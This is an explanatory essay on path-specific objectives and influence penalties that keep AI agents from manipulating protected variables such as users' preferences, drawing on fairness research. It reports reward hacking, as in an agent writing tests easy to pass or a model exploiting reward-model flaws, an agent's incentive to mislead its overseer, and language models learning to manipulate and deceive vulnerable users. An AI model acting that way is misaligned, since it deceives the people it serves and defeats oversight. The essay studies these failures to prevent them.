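In the causal diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows to Z from both the agent's actions and S. If the arrows from S stayed, the agent could still gain reward through Z by changing something in S that then changes Z. Without either set of arrows, no directed path leads from the decision through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. This holds only if the default course does not depend on the agent's action in any way.

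The paper illustrates the method with a small example. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round takes too much time and earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself.

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. If Z is the person's position, the path-specific objective scores each plan as though the person had stayed on the path. The short way then counts as blocked even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The designer intends this low return because the reward function leaves out something they care about.

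The path-specific agent still responds to Z, so it takes the short way if the person falls into the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then used the open path, earning 1.43 on average. They also calculated a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging. By that measure, the ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent 1 and the error-prone version 0.9.

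In this example, the designer could have written the penalty of 11 into the reward. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where that isn't possible. For instance, an agent that rewrites its own reward function may delete the penalty for doing so.

The path-specific agent can still cause side effects, like the recommender that serves scandal to get immediate clicks. If the short route were open but so narrow that the agent would knock the person into the river as it passed, the agent would still take it.

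### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Several earlier safety proposals are path-specific objectives that differ in their choice of Z and its default course. Most of the proposals in the table come from a list by Farquhar and colleagues. The last comes from *Human Control* (2023), which analyses how an agent can prepare for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to cause or prevent it.

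| Proposal | Protected component | What the score uses in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | A user's preferences | The preferences as first measured |
| Current reward function optimization | The reward function | Today's reward function, applied to future states |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | The one that would have resulted from a default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces feedback | Feedback on a different action from the one taken |
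| Causal indifference | A shutdown instruction | Fixed probabilities that the instruction will come |

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. It trains an agent on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful that step will be later, and not on what actually happens later. The paper proves that the agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but none on later states or rewards. In one experiment, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write test cases for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA did not, and the agent trained with MONA wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

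According to the MONA paper, the method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would supply, but a model could still behave this way for other reasons, such as a "character" its developers gave it. The agent also keeps an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

### When another variable stands in for Z

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman published a counterexample that shows a different weakness in some designs. These designs predict what users would do if the agent had not changed their opinions, and reward the agent according to that prediction.

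Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The agent chooses each new player's first opponent to maximize sales. A known trick is to match the newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, blames the opponent's weapon and buys one. To stop this, the designer treats the player's ranking of the weapons, R, as the protected component. The agent must predict purchases using the player's original ranking, R₀, instead of R.

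In the easy version, the agent chooses between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword that costs more but works equally well. New players start out knowing that the swords are equivalent, so losing to either teaches them the same lesson, that swords are useful. Their gameplay knowledge, K, is therefore the same whichever opponent the agent chooses, and only R differs. When the agent replaces R with R₀, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it no longer has a reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy sword.

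Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A mace handles differently, so a player who loses to one starts learning to use it. K and R now change together. The prices in the table, $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, are invented.

| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge K | Ranking R | What players buy | Prediction based on R | Prediction based on K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
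| Longsword | Sword skills | Equal | Longsword, $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Mace higher | Mace, $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Equal | Never observed | $5 | $20 |

The agent's score depends on the last row, which describes a player who has learned mace skills but still ranks the weapons equally. No such player appears in the data. A model that explains purchases by R fits the first two rows as well as one that explains them by K. If the agent happens to learn the model based on K, then K acts as a proxy for R, so replacing R with R₀ changes nothing and the agent keeps matching newcomers with mace players.

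More data might include a few players who fit the last row, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose opponents for everyone based on how this one artist behaves.

The researchers who developed the incentive analysis agreed that removing a control incentive does not make a variable safe from influence, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. They replied that the analysis captures whether an agent can have the goal of controlling the variable as a means to something else. They had added "instrumental" to the name of the incentive to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than this suggested, because when the variables share information, an agent can learn to behave as if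 it were deliberately manipulating the protected one.

Under the theorem, an agent gains nothing through Z if its score comes from the correct causal model with the right arrows removed. Armstrong and Gorman's example does not contradict this, because their agent has learned the wrong causal model from good data and so does not meet the theorem's condition.

### The bank's arithmetic applied to the game

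The linear example about the bank can show how much a proxy matters in the game. This is a derivation, not a published result. Suppose a player spends K + 2R dollars, where R is 1 after a match against a mace and 0 after a match against a longsword, and K is R plus noise with variance 0.25. The agent has tried each kind of match half the time. Facing a mace raises spending by $3 on average, $1 through K and $2 through R.

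If the agent's prediction model includes both variables, it learns weights of 1 for K and 2 for R. The designer can then hold R at its original value, so the mace match gets credit for only $1. If the model leaves out R, the weight on K rises to 2, just as the weight on savings did at the bank, and the match gets credit for $2.

Suppose each mace match also costs the company $1.50, perhaps because some players give up. An ordinary agent still arranges these matches, since $3 exceeds $1.50, and so does the agent whose model never sees R, but the agent that learned the effect of R separately does not. If the cost were 50 cents, all three would arrange the matches, and the path-specific agent would change players' rankings as a side effect of teaching them to use a mace.

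A path-specific objective is therefore closer to the remedy of Grabowicz and colleagues than to deletion. Both methods first estimate the effect of the protected variable and then neutralize it. This works only if the protected variable and its proxies vary separately in the data, as they do in this calculation but not in Armstrong and Gorman's table.

The designer could also remove K from the score. But learning to play is a good reason to buy a weapon, and a company might want to reward its agent for teaching players. Other proxies may also remain after K is removed. Each removal leaves less to reward the agent for, much as a lender predicts repayment less accurately with each proxy it removes.

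### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated recommender system from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a study of algorithms that change the population they learn from. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the system shows articles to a sample of users and earns a point for every click. Users who click become more loyal and turn up more often. By assumption, users also become more interested in whatever the system shows them.

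The simulation trains 20 small neural networks at once. Each network learns from its own users' clicks to predict what they will choose, and every ten steps the networks with the best scores replace those with the worst. This replacement can favour a network for having made its users more predictable, even if learning from clicks does not. The researchers therefore calculated the score used for replacement as though users' preferences had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: preferences fixed at their starting values, preferences that would have resulted from random recommendations, and a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step.

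They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 different random seeds. Under all three defaults, preferences drifted less from their starting point than under ordinary training, and the default based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was comparable, and the calculation added less than 15% to the training time. User loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended. They had left it unprotected because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

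However, the drift did not stop. Even an untrained network that recommended articles at random caused some, because the simulated users grow fonder of anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it keeps showing users the topics they already like. We can reasonably attribute the drift that path-specific training removed to the incentive. The rest came from how the users respond to recommendations, which no change to the score can alter. These amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions about users, so they don't show how much drift an incentive causes on a real site.

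The researchers compared their method with context-swapping, the remedy proposed by Krueger and colleagues. Context-swapping moves each learner to a different group of users at every step, so that it rarely benefits from changes it made. It had worked in simple tests but not in the original recommender experiments. The new runs help to explain why. At first, swapping slowed learning and the preferences drifted less. But the variety of users eventually made the networks more accurate, and the drift became larger.

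### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to change a protected variable Z makes an agent safe only if Z is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, in computer security, making people type a command before they delete their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

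They suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function kept separate from the rest of the system, and for political opinions, which already withstand pressure from many directions. They offer no measurements for either case. Stability is also hard to establish, because no number of harmless examples can rule out a harmful one. By definition, some behaviour will harm any variable that an agent could manipulate on purpose, so stability depends on whether the agent will have another reason to behave that way.

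Removing the incentive does not always stop the influence. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for choosing articles that interest a reader given the reader's present views, and gets no credit for changing those views. The articles that interest the reader most may also radicalize, in which case the recommender would still radicalize people systematically.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI assistant is scored throughout by Derek's original preferences, so it gains nothing by changing them. Its highest-scoring plan is still to urge him to become a poet and keep encouraging him. His preferences then change, and he rates each further step at −10. Scoring the assistant by the preferences he would have had without it leads to the same outcome, because the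 assistant would still get credit for the poetry.

### Where the comparison with deletion breaks down

Removing Z from an objective has the same important weakness as deleting G. Both block a route to the unwanted effect without checking whether it still occurs. To find out, someone has to compare approval rates across groups, or readers' tastes with and without the recommender.

But the two methods leave different incentives. After deletion, a model that can guess the group will reproduce biased past decisions more accurately, so training favours proxies for the group, and richer data make these easier to find. A path-specific score based on the correct causal model gives no credit for effects that pass through Z, and further optimization doesn't change that. This advantage over deletion lasts only as long as the causal model is correct.

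Deleting race also withholds information, whereas a path-specific agent can observe Z and respond to it. For example, a recommender can learn that a reader likes sport and show more of it. Hiding Z from the agent would be the direct equivalent of deleting race, but it would not remove the incentive to change Z. An agent that cannot see readers' tastes can still learn from experience that showing ten days of scandal leads to more clicks later.

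The size of the remaining effect is harder to predict for an agent. At the bank, the correlation between savings and group determined how much of the clerks' bonus returned. For an agent, the remaining influence depends on how Z responds to behaviour that the agent has other reasons to choose. It may be zero, or it may be as large as if the designer had done nothing, for example when the articles that readers already prefer also narrow their tastes.

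Both kinds of remedy also need data about the variable they protect. A lender has to know its customers' race to average it out of a model, but as Sharma notes, lenders rarely observe race directly and usually estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. The designer of a path-specific objective has to measure Z, which can be as hard to observe as a reader's preferences, and then estimate how Z would have developed by default.

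## What happens when the penalty acts on an imperfect measurement?

A protected component such as a reader's tastes is hard to observe, so an influence penalty usually acts on a second model's estimate of the agent's influence, which may be wrong. Training lowers the estimate, but the agent's real influence may fall, stay the same or grow.

Fairness researchers have the same problem when they estimate how strongly a model's decisions depend on race or sex and then train the model to lower that estimate. They have documented three ways the estimate can reach zero while unfair treatment remains. All three can also happen with agents, although one theorem about these failures does not apply to agents.

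### How training enforces independence

A common method trains two networks against each other. Suppose a model turns a person's text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and bases its decision on that list. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the person's protected attribute from the same list. During training, the adversary gets better at predicting while the representation changes to make its predictions worse:

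the adversary minimizes L_adv,
the main model minimizes L_task − λ · L_adv.

L_adv is the adversary's prediction error, L_task is the main model's error on its own task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If no classifier could predict the attribute from the representation better than chance, neither the representation nor any decision based on it would contain information about the attribute. But training shows only that one particular adversary failed to predict it.

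Some simple mathematics shows why this matters. With two groups of equal size, the best possible classifier guesses a person's group correctly with probability

1/2 + TV/2.

TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions. It is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A classifier that identifies the group correctly 56% of the time shows that TV is at least 0.12. Accuracy of 50% doesn't show that TV is 0, because a better classifier may exist.

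Estimates of mutual information have the same weakness. A network can learn to predict a protected variable u from an action a, giving each value a probability p(u | a). If P(u) is the overall frequency of u, the average of log p(u | a) − log P(u) estimates the mutual information, and with enough data

estimate = true mutual information − the predictor's average error.

The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. A poor predictor therefore makes the dependence look smaller than it is. Another popular method trains a network to tell real pairs of a and u from shuffled ones, and also approaches the true value from below. In both cases, training can lower the estimate by making the dependence harder for the network to detect, without removing it.

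### A policy that hides a sensitive state

Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, use such a penalty in reinforcement learning. Part of the state, u, is sensitive, such as an employee's medical condition, while the agent's actions are public. Anyone who sees a single action a_t should learn almost nothing about u_t, even if they know the policy and have unlimited computing power. As with deleting race, withholding u from the agent would not be enough. The agent therefore maximizes

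E[r_1 + … + r_T] − Σ_t λ_t · I(a_t; u_t),

where I is mutual information and the weights λ_t can differ from one step to the next. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Train a network on the batch to predict u_t from a_t.
3. Use that network to estimate the mutual information and how a change in the policy would affect it.
4. Change the policy to increase the reward minus the penalty.

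The third step is the hardest. An early action can change which states occur later, and therefore how much information later actions reveal. To account for this, the algorithm needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. Without one, Cundy and Ermon can instead penalize the information that the whole history of actions and non-sensitive states carries about the sensitive states. That quantity is never smaller than I(a_t; u_t) but can be much larger, so the penalty may be stricter than necessary.

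In the first test, a virtual assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four servers. The server that matches the owner's address is the fastest and earns 1 per step, while the others earn 0.5. However, choosing the matching server reveals the address. The assistant can also use one step to buy a private connection, after which every server earns 0.9. Without a penalty, the assistant always chose the matching server, which earns 10 over ten steps. Each action revealed 1.38 nats about the address, out of a possible 1.39 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the penalty, it first bought the private connection and then always used the same server. It earned about 8.1 and revealed 0.0047 nats. If the four addresses are equally common, always using one server without buying the connection would have earned only 6.25 on average.

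In the second test, the agent pushes a particle in one of four directions to keep it near a central point while random forces disturb it. One of the particle's two coordinates is sensitive. The predicting network modeled this coordinate as following a bell curve for any given action. Measured this way, the penalty reduced the mutual information to zero. But a second estimate, which did not rely on a bell curve, rose at later steps as the coordinate's distribution became less bell-shaped. Cundy and Ermon suggest using a more flexible predictor.

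An invented example shows how the network can miss so much. Suppose the agent pushes left half the time and right half the time. When it pushes left, the coordinate is −1 or +1 with equal probability. When it pushes right, the coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Both distributions have the same mean and variance, so the network fits the same curve to both and estimates the mutual information as zero. The true value is one bit, because the coordinate identifies the push with certainty.

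In another experiment, the penalty applied only to the agent's first action. The agent treated two groups of customers identically at that step, but its next action revealed a great deal about which group a customer belonged to.

These tests all concern whether an agent reveals a state, not whether it influences that state. Cundy and Ermon show that their constraint is equivalent to demographic parity when episodes last a single step. Like the action-based measure discussed earlier, the constraint would not penalize a recommender that always serves scandal.

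### Adapting the method to influence

The method can be adapted to influence by tossing a fair coin to choose between the trained policy and the baseline. What follows is a derivation, not a published algorithm. A network learns to predict, from the final value of Z, which policy produced it. Let p be the probability it gives to the trained policy. At the end of each run, the trained policy pays a penalty of

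λ · log₂(2p).

Suppose, as before, that readers end up with narrow tastes with probability 0.6 under the trained policy and 0.1 under the baseline. For a reader with narrow tastes, a perfect predictor gives p = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, so the agent loses 0.78λ of reward. For a reader with broad tastes, p = 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31, so the agent gains 0.70λ. The penalty is part of the agent's reward, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use it without a model of the environment. The network has to keep learning as the policy changes.

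The penalty depends on p. If the network doesn't receive the readers' tastes as input, or is too simple to use them, it will give p = 0.5 for every reader. The penalty will then be zero however much the agent changes its readers.

### A new classifier can find what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure means that the information is gone. They trained small networks on tweets to do tasks such as telling positive tweets from negative ones. The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age, with dialect standing in for race. The groups were the same size, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time. After training each network with an adversary, they froze it and trained a new classifier on its representations, using the same design as the adversary and the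 same tweets.

In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, which suggested that removal had worked. The new classifier reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the removal. It was more accurate than the adversary in every setting. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy with and without adversarial training.

| Task of the network | Protected attribute | Without adversary | With adversary |
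|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information. It cut the new classifier's advantage over chance by more than half in the first row, but by only about a sixth for gender. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some settings and made things worse in others. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy in the first row to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

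The researchers found that the removal was incomplete even on the training tweets. Tweets whose authors' race was consistently easy to recover contained rarer words, and the researchers suspect that training doesn't update the model's representations of these words often enough to remove the information. Another plausible reason is that the adversary learns from a representation that keeps changing, while the new classifier learns from a fixed one.

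Removal has improved since then. Researchers now call the general task concept erasure, and often apply it to the representations of a finished language model. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described it as a largely open problem when the classifier can be nonlinear, meaning it can use more than a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared earlier methods on three datasets. In models fine-tuned for the task, even after the best of these methods was applied, the protected attribute could be predicted with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method brought this accuracy close to chance in stages, but made the representations less useful for other tasks.

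*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced that loss. On short biographies processed by the language model BERT, classifiers predicted gender from the cleaned representations with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance for that dataset. They predicted profession, out of 28 possibilities, with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for the method of Akbari and colleagues. On another language model, gender accuracy was still around 63%.

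Simai and colleagues also prove that erasure is complete if the cleaned representation is exactly independent of the attribute and the original can be exactly reconstructed from the cleaned version and the attribute together. They note that training on a limited sample may not meet these conditions. Their theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is already independent of the attribute. If a person's profession reveals something about their gender, no method can keep the information about profession and completely remove the information about gender.

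An adversary's score during training is weak evidence that an influence penalty has worked. A better test is to freeze the finished policy, collect new runs from it and the baseline, and train a new classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds on further runs, the agent is influencing Z, but it may be doing so even if the classifier fails.

Concept erasure has no direct counterpart for influence, because it removes information from a representation after the fact, while an agent's influence changes the reader. Deleting the evidence of narrowed tastes from a database would leave the reader's tastes just as narrow.

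### Equal rates through irrelevant features

A penalty on group averages can lead to bad decisions even when those averages are measured perfectly. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examine a common compromise in fairness that they call a disparate learning process. The learner may use group membership during training, for example to calculate a penalty on unequal hiring rates, but the finished model may not use it as an input. The model can therefore equalize the rates only through features associated with group membership, whether or not they are relevant to the job.

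Their example is a simulated employer with 2,000 applicants, about half of them women. Past hiring depended only on work experience. An applicant with 9 years had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 12 years had about a 99% chance. Women averaged 5 years and men 11, so the employer hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which did not affect past hiring but differed between the sexes.

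Ordinary training produced a rule that hired applicants based on experience. A disparate learning process achieved nearly equal hiring rates between men and women by favouring applicants with long hair. Compared with the first rule, it hired some additional long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women who would otherwise have been hired.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses a similar case from the same research, in which the process reached parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantaged applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning, which would include any women in those fields.

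Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to equalize the rates is to rank applicants within each group by their predicted success and use a different cut-off for each group. A model that cannot use group membership is less accurate unless it makes the same decisions. Separate cut-offs also ensure that no woman loses a job to a woman with lower predicted success. But they explicitly treat the sexes differently, and their legality is disputed. The compromise avoids this only formally, because a powerful enough model can reconstruct a person's sex if other features fully reveal it, and then apply separate cut-offs anyway. The compromise also gives employers a reason to collect features that predict sex, even if those features don't help predict performance.

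This theorem doesn't carry over to agents because it describes the disadvantage of hiding the group from the decision rule. In the coin construction, the trained policy acts only when the coin lands heads, so it can always behave differently from the baseline without seeing the coin.

But the side effect does carry over. Suppose a news site can't observe its readers' tastes, so it counts a reader as narrow if they click on only one section of the site. Under the baseline, no reader counts as narrow. Of 100 readers, 60 enjoy crosswords. The agent gives these 60 readers scandal stories and a daily crossword, and gives the other 40 a varied selection. Everyone clicks on at least two sections, so the measured influence is zero. Yet the agent has narrowed the news tastes of 60 readers, and it chose them by their interest in crosswords, which is as irrelevant here as hair length is to hiring.

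Unlike the employer, who can't change applicants' hair length, the agent could also get more readers interested in crosswords. It could then serve these readers scandal too without increasing the penalty.

### Equal on each attribute but not on combinations

A lender's approval rates can be the same for both races and for both sexes but differ completely for combinations of race and sex. Suppose a lender's applicants are divided equally among the men and women of two racial groups, a and b. If the lender approves every woman in group a and every man in group b but refuses everyone else, it approves half of each race and half of each sex.

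*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), by Kearns and colleagues, addresses this problem by requiring similar approval rates for a large collection of subgroups. For every subgroup c in the collection, the condition is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | in c) − P(Ŷ = 1 | not in c)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap allowed.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes the results of Kearns and colleagues. Checking whether a classifier meets the fairness condition for every subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance even when no rule fits the data perfectly. No efficient method is known for the worst cases, but ordinary machine learning often works in practice. Kearns and colleagues therefore framed the problem as a game between a learner, which improves the classifier, and an auditor, which looks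 for the subgroup with the largest violation. In 2019, they reported that common fairness methods frequently satisfied parity on each attribute but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

Agents have the same problem, because the coin that selects the policy can be independent of each of two opinions separately but not of the two together.

Suppose each reader is for or against a tax rise, and for or against a new motorway. Under the baseline, the two opinions are independent. The trained policy leads every reader to support both or oppose both.

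| Tax rise | Motorway | Baseline | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 25% | 50% |
| For | Against | 25% | 0% |
| Against | For | 25% | 0% |
| Against | Against | 25% | 50% |

Half the readers support the tax rise under both policies, and half support the motorway. A penalty that checks the two opinions separately is therefore zero. But each of the four rows differs by 0.25, so the total variation distance is

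½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

A classifier given both opinions can identify the policy 75% of the time, but with only one opinion it can do no better than chance. The mutual information between the coin and the pair of opinions is about 0.31 bits, more than in the earlier example where the policy narrowed readers' tastes. Under the baseline, a reader's view on taxes is independent of their view on roads, but under the trained policy, one predicts the other.

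Checking pairs of opinions isn't always enough either. Suppose readers are for or against each of three proposals, and the baseline makes all eight combinations of opinions equally common. A policy could leave only the four combinations in which a reader is for an even number of proposals, each equally common. Each opinion and each pair of opinions would look the same as under the baseline, but the total variation distance would again be 0.5. With 20 proposals there are more than a million combinations, too many for an ordinary survey to estimate how common each one is. A classifier that takes all 20 opinions as inputs can search for differences without listing every combination, though it may miss some.

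Penalties computed one step at a time have a similar gap. Two actions can each reveal nothing about a sensitive state but together identify it completely. Cundy and Ermon's main penalty covers only what a single action reveals about the state at that moment.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) studies a related problem in chains of language-model agents, where each agent has its own private information and passes its output to the next. The paper proves, under certain independence assumptions, that if each of N agents reveals at most ε about its own private information, the final output reveals at most (2^N − 1)ε about all the agents' private information combined. For five agents the limit is 31ε, though real chains may reveal much less.

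In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions, the average estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Penalizing an estimate of mutual information at every agent cut these figures to 0.06 and 0.14. Training targeted this kind of estimate, so a separate measure is more convincing. With the penalty, the two-agent system blocked sensitive information 81% of the time, up from 42%, while its success on harmless requests fell from 95% to 89%. These experiments also concern disclosure rather than influence.

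### Penalties on a reward model

Reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, may score an answer higher because it is long or flattering. Requiring the score to be independent of length is an ordinary fairness constraint, with length as the protected attribute and the score as the decision. This constraint limits what the score depends on, but not a language model's influence on its users.

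*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of this type, based on maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions by comparing their averages on many functions. The penalty can, for example, push the scores of short and long answers towards the same distribution. It can also target flattery and other unwanted features. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the designer must name each unwanted feature in advance, and that it is hard to anticipate everything a language model might exploit.

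Yang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the reward model's representation into a first part that alone determines the reward and a second part meant to hold irrelevant features, such as length. An adversary tries to predict human preferences from the second part, and training makes this harder so that useful information moves to the first. A penalty also limits how much information the first part can hold. On mathematics and dialogue tasks, the resulting reward models predicted preferences better and were less sensitive to length and flattery.

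However, the adversary checks the irrelevant part for useful information, and does not directly check the useful part, which determines the reward, for information about length. The obvious test, following Elazar and Goldberg, would be to train a new classifier to predict an answer's length from the useful part.

Another approach adds penalties during training as problems appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a mental health counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. Every five training steps, a second language model examined 32 answers and could propose a penalty for a recurring flaw that the reward model seemed to score highly. A third model checked every new answer for these flaws and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it found.

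Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality on outside benchmarks eventually fell. About 60% of the counsellor's replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The table shows the benchmark scores.

| Task | Training | Best score | Score at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With added penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
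| Short stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Short stories | With added penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the new method. But the penalized counsellor still scored higher with a different judge, 4.06 to 3.54.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They expanded its original set of roughly 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 more that favoured answers without the bad habits. When they trained a counsellor with the new reward model, its quality again rose and then fell, and most of the habits it developed were new. This suggests that a fixed list of forbidden features soon goes out of date. The added penalties are also limited, because they can act only on habits that have already appeared in the model's answers.

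These experiments are about a language model exploiting a reward model's flaws. They kept the reward model fixed during each run and did not measure whether the answers changed any real person.

### Influence on users who give feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied influence more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering out problematic answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

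An average measurement could easily miss manipulation this rare, just as it could miss the box that only 2% of one group ticked on the loan form. Suppose one user in 50 is vulnerable, and a trained policy changes the opinions of all the vulnerable users and nobody else, while the baseline changes nobody's opinions. Even the best possible classifier, given one user's opinions before and after, could identify the policy only 51% of the time. If the policy manipulated nobody, the figure would be 50%, so during training this policy would look almost the same as a complete success. An auditor could check vulnerable users separately, but would first have to know who they are.

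## How much performance does an independence constraint cost?

If a lender approves two groups at exactly equal rates, but one group repays loans more often than the other, the lender must make some wrong decisions, however good its information. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a lower bound on these errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. A similar argument gives an upper bound on the reward an agent can earn if it may not change the protected component Z.

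### The minimum number of errors

Let p_a and p_b be the shares of groups a and b that would repay, often called base rates. Let Err_a and Err_b be the shares of each group that receive the wrong decision. If approval is independent of group, then

Err_a + Err_b ≥ |p_a − p_b|.

The proof takes two steps. Call the common approval rate q. In group a, q can differ from p_a only through errors, because each good borrower the lender refuses lowers the approval rate and each defaulter it approves raises it. So |p_a − q| ≤ Err_a, and likewise |q − p_b| ≤ Err_b. The distance from p_a to p_b cannot exceed the distance from p_a to q plus the distance from q to p_b, so

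|p_a − p_b| ≤ |p_a − q| + |q − p_b| ≤ Err_a + Err_b.

If the two groups repay at rates of 0.6 and 0.3, their error rates sum to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. The table shows a lender that knows exactly who would repay, with 100 applicants in each group.

| Approvals in each group | Errors in group a | Errors in group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
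| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 110 |

Any approval rate between 30% and 60% reaches the minimum, so the lender can still choose which group bears the errors. Overall accuracy may hide that choice. If group b made up only 1% of applicants, approving 60% of each group would give an overall error rate of 0.3%, even though the lender would be wrong about 30% of group b.

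If the lender allows a gap between the approval rates, the minimum falls by the size of that gap. With a gap of 0.1, the two error rates in the example must sum to at least 0.2.

### The cost for an imperfect lender

Independence may add less error than the theorem's minimum, because real lenders make mistakes even without the constraint. The earlier lender, which approved 50 of 100 applicants in group a and 32 of 100 in group b, made 20 errors in each group, so its error rates already sum to 0.4. The repayment rates were 0.5 and 0.2, so the minimum is only 0.3. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that this lender could equalize its approval rates without increasing the sum of its error rates.

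The lender can't if it knows nothing about the applicants beyond its own decisions. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is then to refuse 18 of the approved applicants in group a, chosen at random. Since 80% of them would have repaid, the lender on average turns away 14.4 good borrowers and avoids 3.6 defaults. Its overall error rate rises from 20% to 25.4%.

A lender with a detailed score can do better by choosing whom to refuse. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error rate any classifier could reach at a given approval gap, using only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. The best classifier uses a different cut-off for each group, as Lipton and colleagues also found. Without a constraint, the most accurate cut-off is a 50% chance of repayment. For two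 groups of equal size, a penalty of 0.1 per unit of approval gap moves the cut-offs to 60% for the favoured group and 40% for the other.

These cut-offs explain why the first reductions in the gap usually add few errors. The first decisions to change are about people whose chance of repaying is close to 50%, and the lender would often be wrong about them either way. Refusing someone with a 51% chance adds only 0.02 expected errors, while refusing someone with a 90% chance adds 0.8.

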